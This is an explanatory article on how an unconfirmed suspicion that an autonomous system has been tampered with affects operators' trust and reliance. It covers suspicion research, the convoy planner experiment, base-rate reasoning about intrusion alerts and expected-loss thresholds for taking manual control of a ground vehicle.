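# How doubt about a system's integrity erodes operator trust when no compromise is confirmed

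## What operators trust, and what integrity means

People now supervise many machines that run by themselves, including drones, airliners, cars, process plants and software agents. In this field, an operator is someone who watches over such a system and can override it or stop using it. Most research on when operators do so concerns machines that break. A less familiar case arises when the machine seems to work but the operator has some reason to wonder whether anybody has tampered with its data or software. An investigation sometimes settles the matter, but often the doubt remains. Findings from laboratories and from systems in service are mixed on whether such doubt is enough to make people stop using a working system.

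For example, an operator might supervise an unmanned ground vehicle carrying supplies along a planned route. The vehicle drives itself, but she can take over with a joystick or order it to halt. At her console several kilometres away, she sees its position on a map and a camera picture delayed by about a second. A warning then appears that someone may have altered the vehicle's navigation data, but the displayed position still looks normal and nothing else on the console changes.

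### Trust, reliance and calibration

The message may change what the operator thinks of the vehicle, what she does with it, or both. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose vocabulary the field still uses, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the vehicle in control or acting on the position it reports. Earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to act or a state of being at risk. Lee and See object that if trust is defined as a behaviour, researchers cannot separate its effect from the effects of workload or the operator's confidence in her own skill. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads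 to reliance only if circumstances allow.

Trust and reliance can therefore change independently. Suppose the message shakes the operator, and the trust rating she would give drops from 6 out of 7 to 3. But the track is narrow, the picture lags, and she doubts that she could drive the vehicle better by joystick, so she leaves it in control. Her trust has fallen, but her reliance has not changed. Now suppose a colleague in her place thinks the message is nonsense and trusts the vehicle as much as before, but takes the joystick because his standing orders require manual driving after any such message. An experimenter who logged only the controls would conclude that he was the one who distrusted the vehicle. An experimenter who collected only ratings would wrongly expect her to take over and him to leave the vehicle in control. Trust is also difficult to measure, and *Survey of Human Models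 for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes it as one of the "hidden states" that are hard to define precisely or to measure directly.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can actually do. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds the automation's capability and distrust as trust that falls short of it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) name the corresponding errors of behaviour: misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is its neglect or underuse, which they trace most often to false alarms. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is a paper mill where some operators rejected the automated controllers and lost their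 benefits.

Leaving the ground vehicle in control is misuse if somebody has falsified its navigation data, but taking the joystick is disuse if the data are sound and the operator steers worse than the vehicle would have. She cannot see from the console whether the data are sound, so she cannot tell which error she risks. Disuse can also happen without distrust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists among its causes that people fail to notice that they can choose between automatic and manual control, or misjudge what the alternatives are worth. For example, an operator who overrates her own driving may take over a vehicle that she trusts quite well.

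### Integrity, and four ways to lack assurance of it

Information security aims to protect integrity, confidentiality and availability. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people cannot read the information, and availability means that authorised users can access it when they need it. The *integrity* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. It includes authenticity, which is roughly the assurance that data come from their stated source. A shorter definition, also in a NIST glossary, refers to the accuracy and completeness of "assets", which covers the vehicle's software as well as its data.

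An eavesdropper who learns the vehicle's route breaches confidentiality, but the vehicle still drives correctly. A jammer that blanks the position display takes away availability, and the operator knows at once that something is wrong but may not know why. When integrity is lost, the display can keep showing a plausible but false position. It matters here that integrity includes authenticity, because a counterfeit satellite signal can leave the receiver with an unauthorised position without altering any stored file.

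(The literature on trust between people uses the same word for something else. There a person has integrity if they keep to principles that the other finds acceptable. The security sense is the one meant here.)

How much the operator knows about a loss of integrity varies, and it helps to fix four situations.

A *known fault* is an identified error that doesn't involve tampering. For example, the vehicle's distance sensor overstates distances by three per cent, maintenance has reported this, and the operator corrects for it. In a *confirmed compromise*, an investigation has established that, say, somebody replaced the map file. The operator then knows that the system's integrity has failed, but may not know how far the intruder got. In an *unconfirmed suspicion with some evidence*, the camera might show a junction forty metres before its position on the map, or the access log might contain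 an entry that nobody can account for. An attack could explain either sign, but so could an old map or a careless technician. In a *bare possibility*, vehicles of this type are open to attack and someone has said so, but nothing about this particular vehicle has changed since yesterday.

The message on the console could belong to either of the last two. If a detector sent it after finding an anomaly, it is evidence, and its strength depends on the detector. If headquarters sent it to every console after reading a general bulletin, it gives the operator almost no information about her own vehicle, though the wording may be identical. The message may also put her into what psychologists call state suspicion, a temporary mix of uncertainty, perceived ill intent and active thinking about what is going on.

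### Trust after an ordinary fault

There is a long record of experiments on known faults, much of it from simulated milk pasteurisation. The best-known is John Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 study, described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Participants ran two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual control. Over three days they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

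Trust did not recover at once either. Lee and See summarise this work as showing that trust falls and then recovers when a fault is transient, but keeps falling when a fault persists, until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and the occurrence of a fault. A model of this kind implies that the loss of trust after a fault decays exponentially. If a single fault lowers trust by D and the plant runs well afterwards, the loss remaining after time t is D × e^(−t/τ), where the time constant τ measures how slowly the operator's trust responds. About 37 per cent of the loss remains after one time constant and about 14 per cent after two.

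Trust alone did not predict which operators would switch to manual control. Operators weighed it against their confidence in controlling the plant themselves, and tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis supervised by Moray, Lee (1992) fitted a time-series model to trust and self-confidence together, allowing for each operator's standing bias. The model explained 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. That is a lot for a model of human behaviour, but the task used a simplified plant with few other influences on operators' choices.

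Operators could also get this weighing badly wrong. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, examined what people did before severe accidents in the simulation. Operators sensibly switched to manual when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when a disturbance disrupted their manual control, and they kept manual control even when this led to catastrophic failure. By analogy, an operator who has taken over the ground vehicle with the joystick may be slow to return control to the automation.

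Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, report two further experiments on a simulated process plant. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Trust correlated strongly with use of the automation, and operators watched a component more closely the less they trusted it. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it had no effect on the system's overall performance. So even in this line of research, trust depends on more than the plant's output, though operators still need to see something wrong before they lose it.

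A replication supports part of this. In Jieun Lee's 2020 thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, trust fell after a fault and recovered as the machine ran without errors, as in the original study. The results did not support Muir and Moray's claim that trust develops in a set order, starting with faith in the machine. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that faith was not the best predictor of trust. The thesis also concludes that faults in the process-control task can have relatively small effects on trust. Its first experiment had only 12 participants, all male students, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than any estimate of its size.

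Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results hurt trust more than a large but constant error, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. For example, an operator who knows that her distance sensor reads three per cent long can still rely on it. Yang and colleagues found that an automated aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. They had 75 people do 40 trials of picture recognition with an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Trust fell further after a failure if the person's final answer was also wrong.

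Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulator with conditional automation, which lets drivers do other things, though they must take over on request and notice failures. Each made three drives of about 15 minutes along the same 33 kilometres of motorway, with videos to watch on a tablet, and answered one question about trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, eight times per drive. The low-risk drive had sunshine and a reliable car. The high-risk drive had heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking, and the drivers believed that half their payment depended on how well it went. In the third drive the automation failed, twice swerving into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for half the participants and late for the others.

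| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of gaze on the video | 42% | 27% |

Attitude and behaviour moved together here, though behaviour returned to normal sooner. After the outright failure, trust fell by an average of 31 per cent in the early group and 35 per cent in the late group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the early group, where Ebinger and colleagues traced the recovery, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended and kept rising for two more ratings. Glances at the road rose with the failure and fell again just as promptly.

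Average trust was about a third lower in the high-risk drive than in the low-risk drive, although the car never left its lane. This is weak evidence that doubt alone erodes trust, mainly because rain, money and swerves all changed at once. The swerves were slight, but they were visible misbehaviour by the automation, and the design cannot show what the drivers would have done in the rain with a car that did not swerve. It matters less that everyone drove the low-risk route first, since Ebinger and colleagues reasonably argue that growing familiarity would have raised trust in the second drive and so worked against their result.

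In all these experiments, the experimenters varied how well the automation worked, and participants could see it working less well. There were no real or simulated attacks on the plants or cars, and nobody warned participants that an attack might have taken place. Lee and See describe three grounds of trust: performance is what the automation does and has done, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it and whether it is being used as they intended. The experiments varied performance. But an operator can doubt a vehicle's integrity even when its performance record is unchanged. The doubt is then about process and purpose, that is, whether the vehicle still runs the software its engineers wrote and whose ends that software now serves.

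Words alone may be able to shift behaviour. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, and a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the slowing. But that rumour was reassuring and concerned ordinary unreliability. The fault experiments are also hard to apply to the ground vehicle, because its console shows no visible fault, such as the one at trial 26, a swerve or a wrong answer, from which to trace a decline in trust. Trust may not recover in the same way either. A pump that runs smoothly for twenty trials gives its operator good evidence that it works, but a falsified position may look smooth because someone made it look that way.

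## Suspicion and how it differs from distrust

Suspicion is the state in which an operator has to work out what is going on before she knows how much to trust a system. Reading that somebody may have altered her vehicle's navigation data can put her in this state, whereas if she sees a pump fail, she can simply trust it less. Paguirigan (2008), in *Suspicion Modeling in Support of Cyber-Influence Operations/Tactics*, places suspicion before distrust. In his account, technology violates a user's expectations, which may arouse suspicion, and the user then re-examines the technology and decides to trust or distrust it.

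Distrust, on this view, is a verdict, and a suspicious person has not reached one yet. (This sense of "distrust" is wider than Lee and See's, because it includes a negative judgement that the machine deserves.)

### Three components at once

Later work uses the definition in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014), which reviewed the literature on suspicion in psychology, communication, management, marketing, neurology and other fields. Under this definition, state suspicion requires uncertainty, perceived ill intent and cognitive activity to occur at the same time. It differs from trait suspicion, which is a lasting disposition to be suspicious. A pilot study in *The Development of IT Suspicion as a Construct and Subsequent Measure* (Olson, 2009) had already found that the state and the trait behave as independent parts of the construct.

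*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko et al., 2017), the final report of a US Air Force research programme, breaks suspicion into uncertainty, possible ill will and cognitive activity. Uncertain users suspend judgement while they collect evidence about the technology. They also consider whether someone behind it, such as its developer, the organisation that runs it or a hacker, is using it against their interests. Cognitive activity is the effort of gathering evidence and thinking of explanations for whatever seems wrong.

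If one component is missing, the operator's state is not suspicion. An operator who is certain that a hacker controls her vehicle has no uncertainty left, so she distrusts it. If she wonders why the map looks odd but doesn't consider that someone might be responsible, she is puzzled. If she accepts that a hack is possible but gives it no thought, she has at most a background worry.

Bobko and his co-authors put these components into a three-stage model. The first stage consists of cues in the situation, such as technology that performs differently than the user expected or gives incomplete information. In the second stage, individual filters determine how much suspicion a cue produces in a particular person. The proposed filters include propensity to trust, general mental ability, creativity, faith in humanity and need for cognition (roughly, a taste for effortful thinking). The third stage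 is suspicion itself, with its consequences for the person's thinking and decisions.

Suppose the map shows the ground vehicle standing still for two seconds while the camera picture keeps moving. An operator with a high propensity to trust may attribute this to delay on the link and forget it. A colleague who likes puzzles and has a lower opinion of people may wonder who else has access to the link. He opens the access log to check, and stops watching the road while he reads it. This distraction occurs even if nobody has tampered with the vehicle.

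Bobko and colleagues conclude that trust inhibits suspicion, while distrust can trigger it. So distrust may result from suspicion, and if it lasts beyond the incident, it may cause new suspicion later.

Much of the model consists of proposals for research, and Calhoun and colleagues noted in 2017 that most of the suggested cues were still untested. They also raised the possibility that telling users outright to be suspicious removes their uncertainty, and with it the suspicion. If so, operators who receive a blunt attack warning might move straight to distrust or dismiss the warning, without investigating much in either case.

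### Four cases

The definition is easier to judge against particular cases. In the table, the operator of the ground vehicle meets four of them.

| What the operator knows | Uncertainty | Perceived malice | Active thinking | Her state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The distance sensor is broken | Little | None | Little, once she has a workaround | Distrust of the sensor |
| A colleague says someone hacked the vehicles | High | Yes | Yes, if she takes it seriously | Suspicion |
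| The supplier announces a vulnerability | Some | Only as a possibility | Varies | Uncertainty, or the start of suspicion |
| One reading is odd, and she suspects nobody | High | None | Yes | Plain uncertainty |

A broken sensor is the clearest case of distrust. The operator has concluded that the sensor is unreliable, but she need not distrust the rest of the vehicle.

A rumour can supply all three components without any evidence from the vehicle. Other people's suspicion may also strengthen the operator's. In a small experiment that Calhoun and colleagues summarise, 31 participants watched videos of students who might have cheated and then discussed them in groups. Participants were more suspicious after the discussion, particularly when the group included a confederate of the experimenters who voiced suspicion. The effects were large, but the participants were judging people, so applying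 the result to vehicles is a guess.

The supplier's notice is harder to classify because, according to it, a stranger could alter the navigation software, but none is known to have done so. Under the Air Force report's definition, an operator perceives malice if she considers it possible, with no threshold of probability. A conscientious operator would then count as suspicious whenever she thought hard about a security bulletin. A stricter reading would exclude her until she believed that an attacker was at work, but by then much of her uncertainty would be gone. The sensible reading is probably that she must be seriously weighing malice as one explanation for what her own vehicle does. She would meet that test if the notice made her wonder whether tampering caused yesterday's detour, but not if she filed it and forgot it.

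An odd reading can also turn into suspicion if the operator starts to think someone may have caused it deliberately. Ordinary malfunctions seem able to raise suspicion too. In *Using Noninvasive Brain Measurement to Explore the Psychological Effects of Computer Malfunctions*, Hirshfield et al. (2014) used near-infrared light to record users' brain activity while their computers malfunctioned. The cognitive and emotional changes they measured correlated with the levels of suspicion and trust users reported.

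### Why malice changes the inference

Whether there is an author matters because it changes what the operator can learn from the vehicle's behaviour. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that the navigation has an intermittent fault, and that such a fault would show itself on any given trip with probability q. After n trips without trouble, Bayes' rule gives the remaining probability of a fault as

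p(1 − q)^n / [p(1 − q)^n + (1 − p)].

When p and q are both 10 per cent, twenty clean trips lower the probability to about 1.3 per cent, which is how a good track record builds trust.

The result is different if, instead of a fault, the concern is that somebody has altered the software and is waiting for one particular delivery. The altered software behaves perfectly on every earlier trip, so q is zero and the formula gives the same 10 per cent she started with. The twenty clean trips are still good evidence against the fault, but they are no evidence against this kind of tampering.

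A worn sensor is as likely to fail on an empty road as at a narrow bridge, so uneventful trips are a fair sample of how it will behave at the bridge. An attacker can choose to cause the failure at the bridge, where it would do more damage. Uneventful trips are then not a fair sample, and the expected loss is higher for the same probability of failure.

Comparing instruments also helps less. If the map position and the wheel counter each go wrong on one trip in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong on about one trip in ten thousand, and rarely by matching amounts, so agreement between them is strong evidence that the position is right. But an attacker who controls the computer that feeds both displays can make them agree on a false position. The operator then needs to know whether any of her instruments is independent of that computer, and a supervisor at a console may have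 no way to find out.

The contrast between faults and attackers is a matter of degree. Some software errors lie dormant until a rare date or coordinate triggers them, and a failing power supply can corrupt two displays together. Attackers may be impatient or clumsy, and may lack access to the camera. A clean record is evidence against an attacker who would have acted by now, but it can't rule out one who is patient and well placed. How likely such an attacker is depends on facts that no vehicle displays.

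### How researchers measure suspicion

Two questionnaires came out of the work on this definition, one for the state and one for the trait.

To develop the State Suspicion Index, Bobko and Odle-Dusseau collected existing questions about suspicion and interviewed five undergraduates about times when they had become suspicious while using a computer. They tried a first version on 52 bank employees and revised it. Bobko et al. (2014) published the measure in *The Construct of Suspicion and How It Can Benefit Theories and Models in Organizational Science*. Respondents agree or disagree on a five-point scale with statements about an event they have just been through. Of the twenty items, six concern malice ("I felt like I was being taken advantage of"), five concern uncertainty, four concern cognitive activity, and five concern suspicion in general.

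The scoring does not quite match the definition. State suspicion requires all three components at once, but researchers who want an overall score average the items, so a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. On a seven-point version of the scale, someone who gives the highest answers on uncertainty and cognitive activity, the lowest on malice and the midpoint on general suspicion scores 4.45, while someone who answers 4 throughout scores 4. The first person scores higher even though he sees no malice and so isn't suspicious by the definition.

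Four of the six malice items are also reverse-scored statements of confidence, such as "I had confidence in the integrity of the whole process". An operator who thinks the maintenance crew is careless would disagree with that statement, which would raise her malice score even though she suspects nobody.

The Suspicion Propensity Index measures the trait with eleven short scenarios from everyday life. Each scenario has four possible reactions, and respondents rate how accurately each reaction describes them. In one scenario, a computer runs slower than normal during a search. Carrying on with the search indicates trust. Trying to think of reasons for the slowness indicates uncertainty and cognitive activity, and worrying about a hacker indicates uncertainty and perceived malice. Being certain that something is very wrong and shutting the computer down at once indicates paranoia. Odle-Dusseau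 and Bobko distinguish paranoia from suspicion because a paranoid person feels no uncertainty and has already decided, irrationally, that someone means harm.

This usefully separates doubt from premature certainty, but it also mixes attitude with behaviour. If a workplace requires staff to isolate any machine that behaves oddly, shutting it down at once is correct. An operator who halted her vehicle under such a rule might still be undecided about what had happened.

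In a survey of more than 500 students, scores on the propensity index rose with paranoia, neuroticism and negative mood, as its designers expected. In a separate study of how programmers judge code, scores on the index were related to initial suspicion.

### An experiment with a possibly hacked route planner

The Air Force report also contains a full experiment, "Too busy to be suspicious?", from a group at Wright State University led by Nathan Bowling. It was an unpublished manuscript when the report appeared. In the experiment, 261 undergraduates directed a simulated military convoy through a city. On each trial they chose among three routes using a map, figures on traffic, fuel and road quality, and advice from an automated route planner. They then learned whether their choice was the best, a pass or a fail. They did two practice trials, followed by six test trials.

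During training, every participant read that enemy agents might have hacked the planner and made it unreliable. The experimenters did not simulate an intrusion, but they did control the quality of the planner's advice. For one group the planner always recommended the best route, for another it always recommended the worst, and for a third it gave two good, two middling and two bad recommendations. The experimenters also varied mental workload. Some participants had no time limit and no extra work, some had either a fuel calculation to do by hand or a 15-second limit per trial, and some had both. Each participant filled in an adapted version of the twenty-item scale only once, because repeated questions about suspicion might have caused it.

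Suspicion generally rose as the quality of the advice fell, and was lowest with the good planner, intermediate with the mixed one and highest with the bad one. Bowling's group had expected the mixed planner to arouse the most suspicion because it was the hardest to predict.

| Share of variation explained by | Planner's advice | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Overall suspicion | 5% | 3% |
| Perceived malice | 11% | no significant effect |
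| Uncertainty | 4% | no significant effect |
| Cognitive activity | no significant effect | 3% |
| General suspicion | no significant effect | 2% |

The researchers conclude that performance quality matters more than consistency. They don't discuss the possibility that consistently bad advice may have looked deliberate. A planner that picked routes at random would recommend the worst of three on all six trials only once in 729 runs, so this pattern suggests intent or a systematic error, such as a list sorted in the wrong order. Participants who had heard about enemy agents and then saw the pattern had some reason to suspect malice. Not all of them saw the whole pattern, though, because a third rated their suspicion after the first test trial and another third did so after the third trial.

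Busier participants were generally less suspicious, though the effect was small. This fits the idea that suspicion takes mental effort, which would mean that busy operators are less likely to notice an attack. But if busy people lacked the capacity to be suspicious at all, workload should also have weakened the influence of the planner's advice on suspicion, and it did not. The manuscript's discussion includes perceived malice among the components of suspicion that workload reduced, but the analysis found no significant effect of workload on perceived malice.

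People with a higher propensity to trust others reported slightly less suspicion. The correlations were between −0.15 and −0.21 for the overall score and for every component except uncertainty, which accounts for 2 to 4 per cent of the variation. Propensity to trust people would therefore be a poor predictor of which operators will doubt a machine.

The convoy study's main limitation for judging whether doubt alone erodes trust is that every participant received the warning, so there was no unwarned group to show how much suspicion it caused. In a ground vehicle experiment that did vary the warning, it did not raise suspicion by itself. Among the convoy participants, who had all heard the same thing about hackers, those whose planner worked well were the least suspicious. Good performance apparently reassured people even after a warning. That is helpful if the planner is sound, but a patient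 attacker could take advantage of it by letting a compromised planner perform well at first.

### Cues that come and go

The convoy study took only one reading per person, so it could not follow suspicion as it developed. *Enhancing the understanding of suspicion development across time* (Barelka, Bobko and Wesselmann, 2023) tracked that development in two experiments based on the staged model and set in a virtual environment. The cues were discrepancies from what participants expected, the kind of teammate (human or virtual) and the kind of goal (social or performance), and the filter was impulsivity.

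Discrepancies raised suspicion, as the model predicts, by an amount that depended on the type of goal and how impulsive the participant was. When the experimenters introduced discrepancies and later removed them, they found a contrast effect, in which people judge the present against what came just before. An operator's suspicion may therefore depend on the order of events as well as on what her console now shows.

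This supports the first two stages of the model better than the convoy study does, because it tests a cue and a filter together. It still concerns visible discrepancies. Barelka and colleagues did not test whether people grow suspicious of a system that behaves exactly as they expect, as when an operator sees a warning on her console but her map looks normal.

### Is suspicion only low trust?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still argue that "suspicion" is only another name for the drop in trust that follows a warning or a bad recommendation. Giving an existing concept a second name is a general problem in psychology. *Read My Lips No New Constructs* (2025) argues that the proliferation of constructs in work psychology is occasionally good but usually bad, that researchers often have incentives to add to it, and that new constructs deserve more scrutiny before anyone introduces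 them.

Some of the convoy data favour the sceptic. The scores for malice, uncertainty, cognitive activity and general suspicion correlated with one another at 0.57 to 0.78, which is high for supposedly distinct things. A statistical model with four separate factors fitted the answers better than models with a single underlying factor, but its own fit was only marginal. Bad advice also raised the malice score without significantly raising the general suspicion score, which is based on items that mention suspicion outright. If participants had come to suspect an enemy agent, both scores would probably have risen. The reverse-scored statements of confidence may explain the difference, since people who had merely lost confidence in the planner would reject them too.

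*Exploring the Unique and Shared Variance of Propensity to Trust and Suspicion* reports the most direct test of the traits, in two studies that used structural equation modelling, a technique for separating what two questionnaires both measure from what only one of them measures. The studies found "some evidence" that propensity to trust and suspicion propensity are related but distinct, and that each predicts outcomes the other does not. This counts against the strongest version of the objection, that the two traits are opposite ends of one scale. The Air Force results are less consistent. In the survey of 500 students, suspicion propensity was unrelated to propensity to trust, but the trust measure was unreliable in that sample. In another of the programme's studies, the two were negatively correlated.

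Distrust may not be just low trust. Min and Zickar (2023), in *The Development and Validation of an Interpersonal Distrust Scale*, found that trust and distrust between people differ in how strongly they relate to other psychological measures. They conclude that the two are described as opposites but work independently.

All of this concerns lasting dispositions or attitudes towards people, so it leaves open whether an operator's passing suspicion of a machine adds anything to a fall in her trust. To find out, researchers would have to measure both in the same operators and see whether suspicion still predicts their behaviour after accounting for trust. Closer monitoring would not separate the two, because low trust was enough to produce it in Muir and Moray's experiments. A better behaviour to measure is where the operator looks for confirmation. A second reading from the same navigation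 computer might satisfy her if she thinks the position sensor is failing, but if she thinks someone has got into that computer, she should want a source the intruder could not have reached, such as a driver on the road who can see the vehicle.

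## How far an unconfirmed doubt should lower reliance

An operator who takes the joystick after a warning may be making a mistake. Nobody has confirmed a compromise, and the vehicle drives as well as it did before the warning. If reliance should follow what a system can do, then her reliance should stay the same, and any drop is disuse.

The conclusion is often right, but the premises don't establish it. An "unconfirmed" doubt may have one chance in a million of being right, or nine in ten. Confirmation also requires an investigation, which takes time, and the operator has to decide now. If she waits for confirmation, she keeps relying on the vehicle in the meantime.

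The vehicle's clean record doesn't rule out a compromise, since a patient attacker would leave it clean. Suppose the operator puts the chance of a compromise at one in 1,000. She thinks half of all attackers would have acted by now, and the other half would wait for one particular delivery. The clean record then lowers the chance to about one in 2,000, and further clean trips before that delivery don't lower it any more.

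A silent detector can give the same kind of false comfort. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation where only two log records in 100,000 came from an intruder. Whether the detector caught most intrusions or hardly any, a record that set off no alarm was almost certainly benign, mainly because attacks were so rare.

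The remaining premise, that reliance should follow what the system can do, is sound if it refers to the next mission and compares the vehicle with the alternative. It also explains what the argument gets right. A general bulletin that such vehicles are open to attack describes a vulnerability that existed before the bulletin was issued. An operator who had already allowed for it has no reason to change anything, but one who had never considered it should now raise her estimate of the risk, even though her vehicle hasn't changed.

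### Comparing expected losses

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures by comparing the expected value of each option. The comparison uses the error rates of each, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. The same method works for a possible compromise.

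Let p be the probability that somebody has compromised the vehicle. The expected loss from relying on it for one mission is

(1 − p) × intact error rate × ordinary loss + p × compromised error rate × attack loss.

The expected loss from manual control is the operator's own error rate times the ordinary loss, provided that the attack does not affect her driving. Write I for the average loss per mission with an intact vehicle, C for the average loss with a compromised one and M for the average loss under manual control. If M lies between I and C, manual control is better once p exceeds

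(M − I) / (C − I).

The figures in this example are invented. The vehicle makes a serious error on 2 per cent of missions when it is intact and 40 per cent when it is compromised. The operator makes one on 15 per cent of the missions she drives. If every error does 1 unit of harm, she should take over only when p, the probability of compromise, exceeds about 34 per cent (0.13/0.38). But an attacker can choose the error, and may send the vehicle off a bridge instead of into a ditch. If attacker-chosen errors do 20 units of harm, the threshold drops to about 1.6 per cent (0.13/7.98).

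The threshold also depends on how well she drives:

| Cost of an attacker-chosen error | Threshold if she errs on 15% of missions | Threshold if she errs on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.08% |

So an operator who believes she errs on 5 per cent of missions, when she actually errs on 15 per cent, will take over much too early. At an attack cost of 20, she would take over whenever p exceeded 0.4 per cent, even though leaving the vehicle in control would be better until p reached 1.6 per cent.

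An unconfirmed doubt can justify lower trust without justifying lower reliance. If p rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the expected loss from an attack grows tenfold, and the operator has good reason to trust the vehicle less. But if each attack error carries a loss of 20, she is still below the threshold, so she should leave the vehicle in control.

The costs depend partly on what people care about, so they can't be determined by arithmetic alone. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* describes a 2020 research project on software that chooses responses to cyber incidents by weighing costs against benefits. There too, the user has to supply the preferences. For the ground vehicle, somebody, probably not the operator in the middle of a mission, has to decide that losing it at the bridge is 20 times as bad as an ordinary error.

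She can also leave the vehicle in control and watch it more closely. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. They argue that organisations concentrate on preventing failures and neglect the probability that a failure leads to harm, which they could lower with faster detection and better means of stopping the system. If closer watching let the operator catch half of the attacker's errors in time, the threshold at a cost of 20 would double to about 3.3 per cent.

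Their framework concerns failures in general, and they have not yet tested it on incident data. It also fits attacks less well than faults. An attacker may strike when nobody is watching and the cargo is valuable, so harm tends to be more likely when it would be more severe. An operator who used average figures for likelihood and severity would underestimate the loss.

### What an alert means

The benchmark requires a value for p, which can come from a sentinel, an automated aid that watches the vehicle and warns of a possible attack. Suppose attackers strike one mission in 1,000, and the sentinel detects 95 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of missions without an attack.

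In 100,000 missions there are then 100 attacks. The sentinel reports 95 of them and also gives 4,995 false alarms. Of its 5,090 alerts, 95 are true, so an alert raises p to about 1.9 per cent. Most people would guess a much higher figure from a detection rate of 95 per cent because they overlook how rare attacks are. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars, where even a sensitive alarm with a low false-positive rate is usually wrong because collisions are rare. Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, gives the example of an imaginary cargo scanner that detects 90 per cent of threats and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of harmless items. If one item in a hundred is a threat, only 15 per cent of the scanner's alarms are true. Cazares was explaining to US defence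 programme managers why operators can find a system useless even when its developers think it is excellent.

Axelsson's installation shows how strict the requirement can be. It produced a million log records a day, about 20 of which came from intrusions. For two thirds of alarms to be true, the detector would have had to catch every intrusion and raise a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, about 2 per cent of alarms would be true. Axelsson believed that security staff would soon learn to ignore such a detector, though this was conjecture. Experiments have since examined how operators respond to alerts.

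For the ground vehicle, a p of 1.9 per cent means that more than 98 in 100 alerts are false. If every error carries a loss of 1, the operator should keep relying on the vehicle, because her expected loss is 0.027 if she does and 0.15 if she drives it herself. If errors during an attack carry a loss of 20, the expected loss from relying on it rises to 0.169, so she should take over even though the alert is probably false.

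The second result holds only narrowly, because it requires attack errors to be more than about 17 times as harmful as ordinary ones and attackers to strike at least about one mission in 1,150. If they struck only one in 2,000, p after an alert would be about 0.9 per cent, and she should not intervene.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal from a computer network's intrusion detector is expensive because so many are false, but that a detector is useless if everybody ignores its signals. The paper analyses "waiting-time policies" as a response to this dilemma. The operator of a ground vehicle can wait simply by ordering it to halt while somebody finds out more.

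### What an independent check adds

Suppose the operator can ask for a second check after an alert, such as a report from a driver on the road who can see the vehicle. The check detects 90 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the sentinel's.

The check clears about 10 of the 95 attacked missions with an alert and about 4,745 of the 4,995 sound ones. A clear result therefore lowers p from 1.9 to about 0.2 per cent, while a second alarm raises it to about 26 per cent. If errors under attack are given a weight of 20, the operator should hand control back after a clear result and take over after a second alarm. If all errors are given a weight of 1, she should rely on the vehicle whatever the check finds, because p is below 34 per cent even after two alarms.

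The table gives the total losses over 100,000 missions for four policies, in units of one ordinary error. It treats the check as free.

| Policy | All errors cost 1 | Attack errors cost 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Always rely on the vehicle | 2,038 | 2,798 |
| Drive manually after every alert | 2,664 | 2,702 |
| Drive manually only after a second alarm | 2,049 | 2,159 |
| Always drive manually | 15,000 | 15,000 |

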